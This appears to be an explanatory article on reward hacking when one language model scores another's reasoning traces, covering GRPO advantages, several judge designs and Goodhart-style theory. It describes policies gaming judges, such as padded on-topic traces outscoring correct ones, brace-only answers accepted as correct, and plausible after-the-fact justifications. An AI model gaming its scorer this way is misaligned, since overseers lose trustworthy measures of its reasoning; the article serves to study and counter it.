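# Reward hacking when one language model scores another's reasoning for relevance

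## Training a language model on a score for its reasoning

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to the same prompt, an outside check scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simplest training schemes score only the answer. Others also score the reasoning, by asking a second language model whether the reasoning is relevant to the question and coherent. The model being trained can then learn to raise that score without reasoning any better, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

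### One step of training

In a simple example problem, a pump adds 12 litres a minute to an empty 240-litre tank, while a leak drains 4 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill? The net gain is 8 litres a minute, so the answer is 30 minutes.

The language model under training is the *policy*. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treat it as a rule that takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy draws each token at random from those probabilities, so eight runs on the tank problem will usually give eight different responses. Each response contains a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, such as "the pump adds 12, the leak takes 4, so the gain is 8", followed by an answer, such as 30. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025)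 trained the models in *DeepSeek-R1* using a prompt template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer.

A *verifier* is any check outside the policy that decides whether an answer is correct. It can be a rule that compares the answer with 30 for the tank problem, or a set of tests that runs the code for a programming task. An *answer reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For the tank problem, a response that ends in 30 gets 1, and one that leaves out the leak and ends in 20 gets 0.

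A *judge* is a language model whose assessment of the policy's output becomes a reward. A *relevance score* is a judge's rating of how far the reasoning bears on the question, and a *soundness score* is its rating of whether the reasoning is coherent and supports the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a judge with four billion parameters. It takes a maths question, a list of criteria for that question and a whole solution, and returns an integer from 0 to 10 that is mostly a soundness score. A language model that compares an answer with a reference solution is both a judge and a verifier.

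An algorithm then turns the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the others in its group. Most of the studies here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

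The last stage is to update the model. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so training raises the probability of every token in an above-average response and lowers it for every token in a below-average one. The reasoning trace is therefore reinforced or discouraged even when no check has examined it. The size of the change is limited by a cap on how much one update can gain by shifting a probability and, in most versions, by a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

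The loop then repeats with the updated policy. To train its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward came from rules that checked answers and format. If a judge model assigned the reward instead, a run of that length would also produce many responses that could trigger a rare mistake in its scoring.

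### The advantage in a group of eight

For a group of responses with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, let m be their mean and s their standard deviation. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1 and one of eight responses passes the check. The mean reward is 0.125. The squared deviations add up to 0.875, and dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.354. The passing response has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If six responses pass, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.463, and each passing response has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.463, or about 0.54.

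| Accepted out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.463 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the accepted case as √(7(1 − q) / (8q)), where q is the share of the group that the check accepts. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. Some authors divide by eight, which would give 2.65 and 0.58.

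A lone success thus pushes the policy more than four times as hard as each of six successes would. Designers usually want this, because a rare right answer to a hard problem carries more information than a common one. But the formula uses only the rewards, so a lone accepted response that relied on a trick still gets 2.47. This is one reason the difficulty of the prompts matters for reward hacking.

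When all the responses in a group succeed, or all of them fail, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the group then contributes nothing to learning beyond the drift penalty. A judge that gives graded scores largely avoids this, since eight wrong answers to the tank problem will rarely have equally good traces. But dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the differences. If seven traces score 0.60 and one scores 0.65, that one gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it were the only correct answer. A slight bias in the judge can therefore affect the update as much as a correct answer would, at least in groups where little else varies.

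### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Designers want the policy to reason well, but they can't measure that directly. They train it on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for good reasoning, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 10. To find out whether the proxy still tracks good reasoning, they need a *gold measure*, a more trusted check that isn't part of the reward. Lyu and colleagues used a rule that compared the policy's final answer with the reference as their gold measure, while a language-model judge alone decided the reward.

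*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't improve, or that worsen, what the reward is meant to measure. In some of the same runs, the policy began answering maths problems with only an opening brace, which the judge often accepted as correct. The researchers had first briefly fine-tuned the policy to produce such strings, because it almost never did so on its own. The runs are therefore evidence of what happens in training after the policy has found a flaw.

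*DeepSeek-R1* contains a less artificial case. While a learned reward for helpfulness kept rising, performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The laboratory calls this reward hacking, and it may well be, but the evidence is indirect, because training a model towards helpful chat could reduce its programming skill even if the score had no flaw.

### Why score the reasoning at all

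Given this risk, a designer needs a reason to reward more than the answer. There are several, some stronger than others.

One reason to score the reasoning is that a reward for the answer is sparse. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, formally define the reward as zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward for the whole response. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per response early in training, and later twice that, with a single judgement of the answer at the end. The update can't distinguish a step that solved the problem from a detour that happened to precede the right answer. A score on the reasoning can provide more information, especially if the judge scores each step. *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO with step scores, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised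 scores of the steps that end at or after it.

A second reason is that an answer reward also rewards lucky guesses and faulty derivations. Mang and colleagues examined correct answers from a small model trained on answer rewards and sorted the faulty derivations into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 and correctly getting 1/4. In 21 cases, which the researchers call "Miracle Steps", the model produced the right expression after steps that did not lead to it.

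In one example, a model must find all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. It tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair with no derivation, checks it only for n = 1, states that it is the solution for every n, and makes an algebra mistake that happens not to affect the answer. A reward based only on the final answer gives this response a score of 1, the same as a proof.

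Such jumps probably happen because the model can often reach the answer without the reasoning. When the researchers made it answer directly, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw. This is consistent with the model having memorised answers during pretraining, but it is only a correlation. Larger models from 2025 showed the same faults in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates come from 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers to them all had flawed reasoning, so they are a poor guide to rates on ordinary questions.

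Rewarding unsound traces that reach the right answer may do less damage than it seems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that under GRPO an answer reward favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning and that groups are large. For example, if 30% of traces are sound, and sound traces succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the average reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Sound traces then get an average advantage of about +1.0 and unsound ones about −0.4. However, an unsound trace that reaches the right answer still gets +1.2, the same as any other correct response.

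Which side is right therefore depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. Where the model has memorised the answer, sound and unsound reasoning may succeed at similar rates, and training then favours sound reasoning only weakly. *FAPO* (2025) adds that flawed solutions with right answers speed up learning early on, when the policy can't yet produce fully correct ones, but may slow it later.

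The evidence is mixed on whether training needs to score the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on answer rewards, counting only problems solved with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. Mang and colleagues trained the same small base model once on an answer reward and once on their judge's score for the whole solution. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained on the judge's score found at least one sound and correct solution to 62.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on the answer reward, and Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50.

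Both teams used a language model to decide which reasoning was sound. In the second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, scored the examples used to train the judge, and checked the final solutions. Human annotators mostly agreed with its checks and found no bias towards the judge-trained model, which partly reduces the concern about using one model for all three tasks.

Rewarding only the steps seems to be the opposite mistake. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared reward schemes on a model with half a billion parameters. Training only on answers favoured correct results at the expense of the steps, while training only on the process often produced longer chains that contradicted themselves, even though each step was plausible on its own. One very small model is weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern when steps are scored one at a time.

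The strongest reason to use a judge is that many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer that a rule can check. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that rule-based checks need problems with accessible correct answers, whereas a learned scorer can rate responses to questions that have none. A designer could drop the judge for the tank problem and lose some detail in the signal, but dropping it for advice would leave no reward.

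None of this makes the judge reliable. The same survey finds that scoring whole outcomes can work better than scoring individual steps in reinforcement learning, and that step scorers may suffer severe reward hacking because their signals are noisier. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned scorers of either type for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in large-scale training. It used them for general requests, but limited the preference-based ones to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final stage.

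### What the judge gets to read

Depending on the study, a judge may see the final answer, the visible response (the answer and any explanation a user would read), or the reasoning trace. Results from one set-up apply only partly to another.

Lyu and colleagues studied judges that compared a policy's answer with a reference. Each judge received the content of the last box in which the policy had written its answer or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters of the response. When a long derivation ended in a box, the judge received only the few symbols inside it. Experiments like this can show that a language model used as a checker rewards empty strings and that GRPO then makes them more common, but not how often a judge misreads a page of argument.

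*DeepSeek-R1* describes both of the other arrangements. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, because the laboratory wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety score covered the whole response, including the reasoning trace. The Codeforces decline appeared with the helpfulness score, so it is evidence about judging visible responses. The 0-to-10 judge used by Mang and colleagues, which scored whole solutions with their derivations, comes closest to scoring the reasoning itself.

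If the judge sees only the answer, the wording of the trace can't affect the score, and training changes the trace only because its tokens receive the same advantage as the answer. Once the judge reads the trace, any phrase in it could raise the reward. An answer can be checked against a reference, but a sound derivation can take many forms, and a judge scoring relevance can compare the trace only with the question.

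Suppose a relevance score from 0 to 1 is the only reward in the tank example. One trace reads: "The question asks how long the tank takes to fill. To answer it, we must consider the capacity of the tank, the rate of the pump and the effect of the leak, which works against the pump. Taking all these factors into account, we can determine the time required." It then answers 20, which is wrong, without showing any calculation. The judge gives it 0.9 because every sentence is about the question. The seven other traces read "12 − 4 = 8, 240 / 8 = 30", and the judge gives each 0.6 because little in them refers to the tank. The wrong trace gets an advantage of 2.47, and the seven correct ones get −0.35 each.

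## How a judge scores reasoning for relevance and soundness

The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 in the tank example are hypothetical. In a real training run, the score depends on the judge's prompt, what the judge reads besides the trace, and the code that turns its reply into a reward.

### From a prompt to a number

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) includes a short judge prompt as a baseline for scoring whole reasoning traces. The judge must be strict, ignore the final answer and not reward length for its own sake. It considers whether the trace shows an understanding of what the user wants, identifies the relevant requirements, develops coherently, avoids unsupported or irrelevant material, and is consistent. It chooses one of five ratings, from "very poor" to "excellent", which stand for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It returns the rating in JSON, which a program can read,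 with an explanation of two or three sentences.

A prompt like this leaves the weighting of relevance against logic to the judge, and no one can recover that weighting from the score. The scale is also coarse, so if the judge rates all eight traces in a group "good", the score can't rank them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for the general case of a constant judge score under GRPO.

A more elaborate design fixes the weights in advance. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, medicine and elementary science. Their judge, GPT-OSS 20B, reads the question, the options, the policy's reasoning trace and chosen option, and sometimes a few background facts. It does not see the correct answer, because its task is to decide whether the trace supports the chosen option, even if that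 option is wrong. It labels the trace on eight axes and returns only the labels.

Code then converts each label to a value between 0 and 1 and computes the score. If it can't find an answer in the response, the response fails the format axis and the whole score is 0. Otherwise, the five other general axes make up 75% of the score, and the average of two subject-specific axes makes up 25%. The code then subtracts a penalty for severe structural failure or unsupported reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the weights gives each axis's share of the score for a mathematics question.

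| Axis | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Evidence grounding (uses the facts given) | 22.5% |
| Answer bridge (leads to the chosen option) | 18.75% |
| Task understanding | 15% |
| Inference coherence | 15% |
| Computation correctness | 12.5% |
| Quantity setup | 12.5% |
| Structure | 3.75% |

A trace with incoherent inferences and wrong arithmetic would therefore still get 0.725, before any penalty, if it did well on everything else. When the score is used as a reward, a model can get most of it without sound steps, though the same mark may be reasonable for a student's work.

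Designers also have to decide how to score empty reasoning. *SAIL-RL* (2025) gives irrelevant or empty reasoning a 0. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a judge whose score becomes a separate advantage, which is set to 0 for an empty trace. Zero is the group's average, so an empty trace gets a higher advantage from the judge than a below-average trace does. The separate reward for correct answers may outweigh this difference, and a policy that never writes empty traces would have no chance to learn to exploit it.

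### When the judge sees the right answer

Other designers give the judge a reference answer. In *EAPO* (2026), which covers open-ended medical questions, the judge reads the patient's question, the reference answer and the reasoning trace, but not the reply to the patient. It scores the trace out of 100, with no separate score for relevance. The criteria are logical coherence (35%), accuracy of medical knowledge (30%), whether the trace considers enough alternative diagnoses (20%), and depth and organisation (15%).

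*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring relevance alone. It trains models to answer factual questions correctly or admit that they don't know. A judge checks whether the reasoning directly addresses the question and whether its key points are relevant. It gives precise and relevant reasoning a 1, and vague or unrelated reasoning a 0. However, the judge also sees the correct answer, and its overall task is to decide whether the reasoning provides precise information for answering correctly.

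This makes the score behave much like a second check on the answer. Wei and colleagues applied the judge to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model before training. It accepted 92% of the traces that ended in a correct answer, 12.1% of those that ended in a wrong one, and none of those that ended in "I don't know". With 48.8% of answers correct and 43.5% wrong, those rates account for the whole average score of 50.2%. The researchers conclude that accuracy and reasoning quality are strongly correlated. That may be true, but a judge that has the correct answer could produce the same figures by marking each trace on whether it reaches that answer.

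Adding the score to the reward achieved little. With a reward for the answer alone, the trained model had a truthfulness score of 37.2 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), and the judge accepted 56.6% of its traces. Wei and colleagues then tried three ways of including the reasoning score:

- Adding half of it to the answer reward raised acceptance to 59.1% but lowered truthfulness to 36.1.
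- Multiplying the answer reward by one plus the reasoning score lowered acceptance to 54.7% and left truthfulness almost unchanged, at 37.0.
- Using it only when the answer was correct lowered acceptance to 55.1% and truthfulness to 35.6.

Differences this small could be noise. However, the multiplication rule has the odd effect of lowering the reward for good reasoning when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer has a reward of −1, which falls to −2 if the judge approves of the reasoning behind it.

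### *Judge Before Answer*

In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that rates relevance, coherence and support for the answer together. They studied questions that contain a false premise about an image, such as asking what the man with the red umbrella is reading when his umbrella is blue. A good response points out the mistake. To generate the questions, one model picked out a fact from a photograph and wrote a caption around it, and another replaced the fact with a false one and asked about something else in the caption.

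Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, was first fine-tuned on example responses and then trained with GRPO on three rewards, for format, for the answer and for the reasoning. The reasoning reward was meant to catch traces that reach the right answer by coincidence or contradict it. A language model judged whether each trace was logically coherent, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether its steps supported the final answer. Coherent, high-quality reasoning received a positive reward, and flawed or irrelevant reasoning received a penalty.

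Li and colleagues do not give the size of the reward or the penalty, the full prompt, or the name of the evaluator, so it is impossible to work out how much relevance counted. It is also unclear whether the evaluator could process the image. Elsewhere they call models that can do so "multimodal", but they do not use the word here, which suggests that the evaluator took only text as input. If so, it could not distinguish an accurate description of the photograph from a fluent but wrong one, and accuracy is most of what matters on this task.

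After fine-tuning and training with all three rewards, the model's overall recognition score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%, and the precision of its false-premise verdicts rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. The team didn't run a version without the reasoning reward or test for gaming, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge.

### A rule that scores relevance

If someone has already marked the relevant material, no judge is needed. In *Towards Transparent RAG*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) built TRACE, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. (It is unrelated to the system in *TRACE* (2026), which rewards the structure of an argument.) Each question comes with 10 or 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, and typically two to four of them contain the necessary facts. The policy first lists the numbers of the paragraphs it considers useful, then writes an analysis, then gives a short answer.

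A rule compares the list with the paragraphs that human annotators marked. An exact match gets 1, any other overlap gets 0.5, and no overlap gets 0. The rule doesn't use the analysis, so it scores the selection of evidence but not the reasoning built on it.

A response can still exploit this simple rule by listing every paragraph, which guarantees a relevance score of 0.5. Ren and colleagues largely fix this with a bonus. Format, accuracy and relevance earn up to 1 point each, and a response that is perfect on all three earns another 10. A perfect response therefore scores 13, while a correct, well-formatted response that lists every paragraph scores 2.5.

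The paper reports no test that removes only the relevance reward. The closest comparison is with plain GRPO, which got 53.4% of answers exactly right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, while the full system got 62.8%. But plain GRPO also lacked the structured format, the bonus and a change to the drift penalty, so the share of the gain due to the relevance reward is unknown.

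With only the bonus removed, the relevance score on HotpotQA fell from 86.2% to 13.6% between training steps 25 and 95, while exact answers rose from 58.4% to 60.4%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus stops the policy from taking shortcuts. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because this run still rewarded relevance. The policy could have scored 50% by listing every paragraph, so it was losing reward that was easy to get. Unstable training seems a more likely cause than reward hacking.

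During the run, the policy's answers became slightly more accurate while its lists of useful paragraphs became mostly wrong, so the answers can't have depended much on the lists.

### Checks for gaming

Few of these studies tested whether the policy had learned to exploit its scorer. CoRA provides the best evidence because Xiong and colleagues scored the finished models' traces with both the training judge and two judges not used in training, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B. The largest gains were for Gemma 2 9B on medical questions. The table compares CoRA with the same model trained on correct answers alone.

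| Measure | Answer reward only | CoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 72.0 | 78.7 | 6.7 |
| Score from Qwen 3 32B | 74.6 | 84.1 | 9.5 |
| Score from Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Correct answers (%) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 1.0 |

The score from the policy's own judge rose the least, which is evidence against the narrowest kind of gaming, where the policy learns the quirks of that judge. The policy could still have learned a style that all three judges overrate, since they used the same criteria and background facts. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. The reasoning may have improved on questions the model lacked the medical knowledge to answer correctly, or it may only have become more convincing. Human experts could settle this, and the researchers recommend comparing the judges with them in future work. Training was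 a single pass over 200 questions, which gave the policy little time to find a weakness.

The judges also differed widely in strictness. On the medical questions, one judge gave the untrained Qwen2.5 7B an average score of 59.3 and another gave it 73.4, although both used the same criteria. Either score therefore depends partly on the choice of judge, not just on the quality of the reasoning.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* uses a better safeguard. During training, one judge compares the reasoning with the text given to the policy. For evaluation, a second judge compares it with a passage of evidence withheld from the first judge. A trace that merely repeats the input could score well in training and badly in evaluation.

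*CLARity* (2025) uses a small language model to reward consistent reasoning, but warns that very small judges miss inconsistencies altogether. Judges with about seven billion parameters can detect them, but may lack the specialist knowledge to tell substantive reasoning from a plausible shortcut. As a remedy, the paper proposes two-stage training that first encourages the policy to analyse every answer option explicitly, and only then relies on the consistency judge.

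Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, uses a judge that reads a list of 7 to 20 criteria, the true outcome, and a response containing both reasoning and conclusion. In a legal experiment with 51 training cases, a small model's accuracy rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, a difference of about three cases. The company leaves robustness to reward hacking for future research.

### Four properties under one score

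Calling a trace "relevant and sound" can mean at least four things. The trace may be about the question. Its steps may be valid, meaning each follows from what came before and relies on true claims. It may support the answer, so that a reader who accepted the trace would expect that answer. And it may have produced the answer, so that different reasoning would have led the policy to a different answer.

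Real traces often have some of these properties without the others. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model correctly chose "swallow" in a science question with near-perfect confidence, but its trace included the false claim that bats lay eggs. In a trace from Wei and colleagues, a model looks up how often the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It finds no document that mentions a win and concludes that the number is zero. The answer is correct, but it doesn't follow from the fact that a few documents don't mention a win.

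Three invented traces for the tank problem, where the right answer is 30 minutes, show the differences more cleanly.

- **Trace A:** "The pump moves 12 litres a minute and the leak 4, which makes 16. 240 / 16 = 15." The answer is 15. The policy worked it out in exactly this way.
- **Trace B:** "The tank gains 12 − 4 = 8 litres a minute, so after 20 minutes it holds 160 litres." The answer is 20. The policy had in fact ignored the leak and divided 240 by 12.
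- **Trace C:** "The tank gains 12 − 4 = 8 litres a minute. 240 / 8 = 30." The answer is 30. The policy had memorised it and would have given it after any trace.

The scores below are based on CoRA's weights and the assumption that the judge gives each axis either 0 or 1. They leave out the penalty, whose size Xiong and colleagues do not specify. Trace A fails on inference coherence and quantity setup, and Trace B fails only on the answer bridge.

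| Trace | On topic | Valid steps | Supports the answer | Produced the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.73 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.81 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 |

The only trace whose reasoning produced its answer gets the lowest score. The two traces with wrong answers get 0.73 and 0.81, and a reader can't tell from either score what went wrong. Other scoring methods would miss other faults. The baseline prompt in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* excludes the final answer from the evaluation, so Trace B's wrong conclusion should not lower its score. A rule like the one in TRACE would give all three traces full marks if it checked only whether they used the right facts from the question.

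The word "coherence", which appears in most of these prompts, adds to the confusion because it can mean either that sentences fit together or that the inferences are valid. Trace A's two sentences fit together and lead smoothly to 15, so a judge using the first, everyday meaning would pass it, while a judge using the second would not. Designers who want valid steps should probably ask the judge about validity separately, as CoRA does with its axes for computation and setup.

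Better prompts can help with the first three properties because the evidence for them is in the text, but the fourth depends on how the policy arrived at its answer, which the text may not show. Suppose two policies both write Trace C, one because it did the sum and the other because it had memorised the answer. The judge, whatever its size, receives the same text in both cases and has no basis for scoring them differently.

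Text can sometimes provide evidence against the fourth property. In Trace B, the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, so it probably came from somewhere else. But finding no mismatch proves little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares some reasoning traces to a "defense attorney" who builds a plausible case for a conclusion that the model reached through a hidden shortcut. Xiong and colleagues similarly concede that, under their own score, a trace can appear supportive without reflecting how the model decided.

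Making the policy state its evidence first, as Ren and colleagues do partly to discourage justifications after the fact, does not show that it used that evidence either. A policy that has memorised an answer can still list suitable paragraphs before giving it. Besides judging the text, CoRA measures the probability that the policy assigns to its chosen option after writing the trace. For Trace C this would be close to 1 whether the policy had calculated 30 or remembered it. Comparing it with the probability after a different trace, or after none, would separate the two cases. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures the causal importance of reasoning separately from features that a judge can see in the text, such as explicit calculations.

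## Why raising a proxy score can lower what it stands for

Designers choose a proxy reward because, in the outputs they have examined, it rises and falls with what they want. Training then changes the outputs, and the proxy may stop tracking what the designers want. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The choice of proxy matters because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes, the reward function directly determines which behaviours the policy learns.

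A trace that wanders away from the question rarely solves it, so relevance and good reasoning probably go together in ordinary traces. This is why a relevance score seems like a reasonable proxy. But a policy can raise the score either by wandering less, which helps, or by talking about the question more and calculating less.

### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score J as a sum of three parts:

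J = r + B + ε

Here r is the true quality of the output, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as overrating long or self-praising answers, and ε is random noise. Their judges score whole responses against written criteria, but the same sum can describe a relevance score. The padded trace for the tank problem that got 0.9 might have a true quality of 0.1, a bias of 0.75 and noise of 0.05. Those numbers are invented. (In their experiments, Wang and colleagues add a known bias to a judge and track it separately.)

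On their definition, reward hacking occurs when the expected bias rises during training while the expected true quality stalls or falls:

dE[B]/dt > 0 and dE[r]/dt ≤ 0

The expectations are averages over everything the policy writes at that point in training, so one overrated trace is not enough to count as reward hacking. If bias and true quality both rise, that isn't reward hacking either, although the score overstates the improvement.

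Averaging a judge's scores reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a judge's scores for the same trace vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 16 independent calls has a standard deviation of 0.025. If the judge also adds 0.3 to the score of any trace that restates the question, the average still contains the whole 0.3, however many calls it includes. A long training run has a similar averaging effect, because random errors push the policy in different directions and largely cancel, while a bias pushes it the same way at every step. A panel of different judges can reduce bias, but only the part that its members don't share.

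Noise still inflates the highest scores, because they tend to go to outputs with errors in their favor. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much of an output's lead over the average score is real when true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The real share is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is 80% when the variance is 0.04 for true quality and 0.01 for noise. Under these assumptions, true quality always rises with the proxy, only more slowly, so this kind of noise can't explain a run in which quality falls.

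### How rare a harmless proxy is

A designer might settle for a proxy that misses some of what matters but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected reward under each function, this means that the set contains policies π and π′ such that

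J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom leaves out the third room but is still unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

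They prove in their main theorem that if the set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable pair must be either trivial, meaning one function gives every policy the same expected reward, or equivalent, meaning both functions rank all policies the same way. Roughly, a set is open if every small change to a policy's action probabilities produces another policy in the set.

The difficulty comes from the fact that policies choose at random. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of trace for the tank problem.

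| Trace | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Restatement of the question | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 |

The judge ranks the three traces correctly but still gives the worse of two policies a higher average score. A policy that always restates the question averages a score of 0.6 and a quality of 0.2, while one that calculates half the time and writes nonsense the other half averages a score of 0.45 and a quality of 0.5. Such reversals would be impossible only if the gaps between the judge's scores were in exactly the same proportions as the gaps in quality.

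The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing about the path that training takes. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets. A language model with a maximum response length satisfies the finiteness assumption. But a real network, even with billions of weights, can't adjust the probability of every token in every context independently, so the set of policies it can reach may not contain an open set. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly prove that any given judge is hackable, though we should still expect it to be.

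Skalse and colleagues present a proof that, for any finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by showing that it fails when the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Visit counts record how often each policy takes each action in each state. Along a line, expected reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so two non-trivial rewards either rank every pair of policies the same way or rank every pair in opposite ways. The same paper confirms the main theorem by a different argument. Designers cannot use either result to determine whether their particular judge is unhackable.

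The definition is also strict, because one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never move from one policy to the other. In the table above, a policy that maximises the judge's score writes correct calculations. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt in which proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Researchers have to measure whether training reaches a reversal.

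### The over-optimisation curve

Later work still builds on the measurement that Gao and colleagues made. They needed a gold measure they could consult constantly, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those labels and supplied the proxy reward. All of these models scored whole responses to general instructions, not reasoning traces.

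The researchers then optimised against each proxy by two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

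- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(a − bd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The starting policy's average gold score is 0. The constant a controls the early gain and b the later loss, and both differ between methods. For the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the slope is 1 − 0.4d. The slope reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the gold score peaks at 1.25, and the score falls back to zero at d = 5.

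| d | KL divergence (nats) | Responses sampled (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

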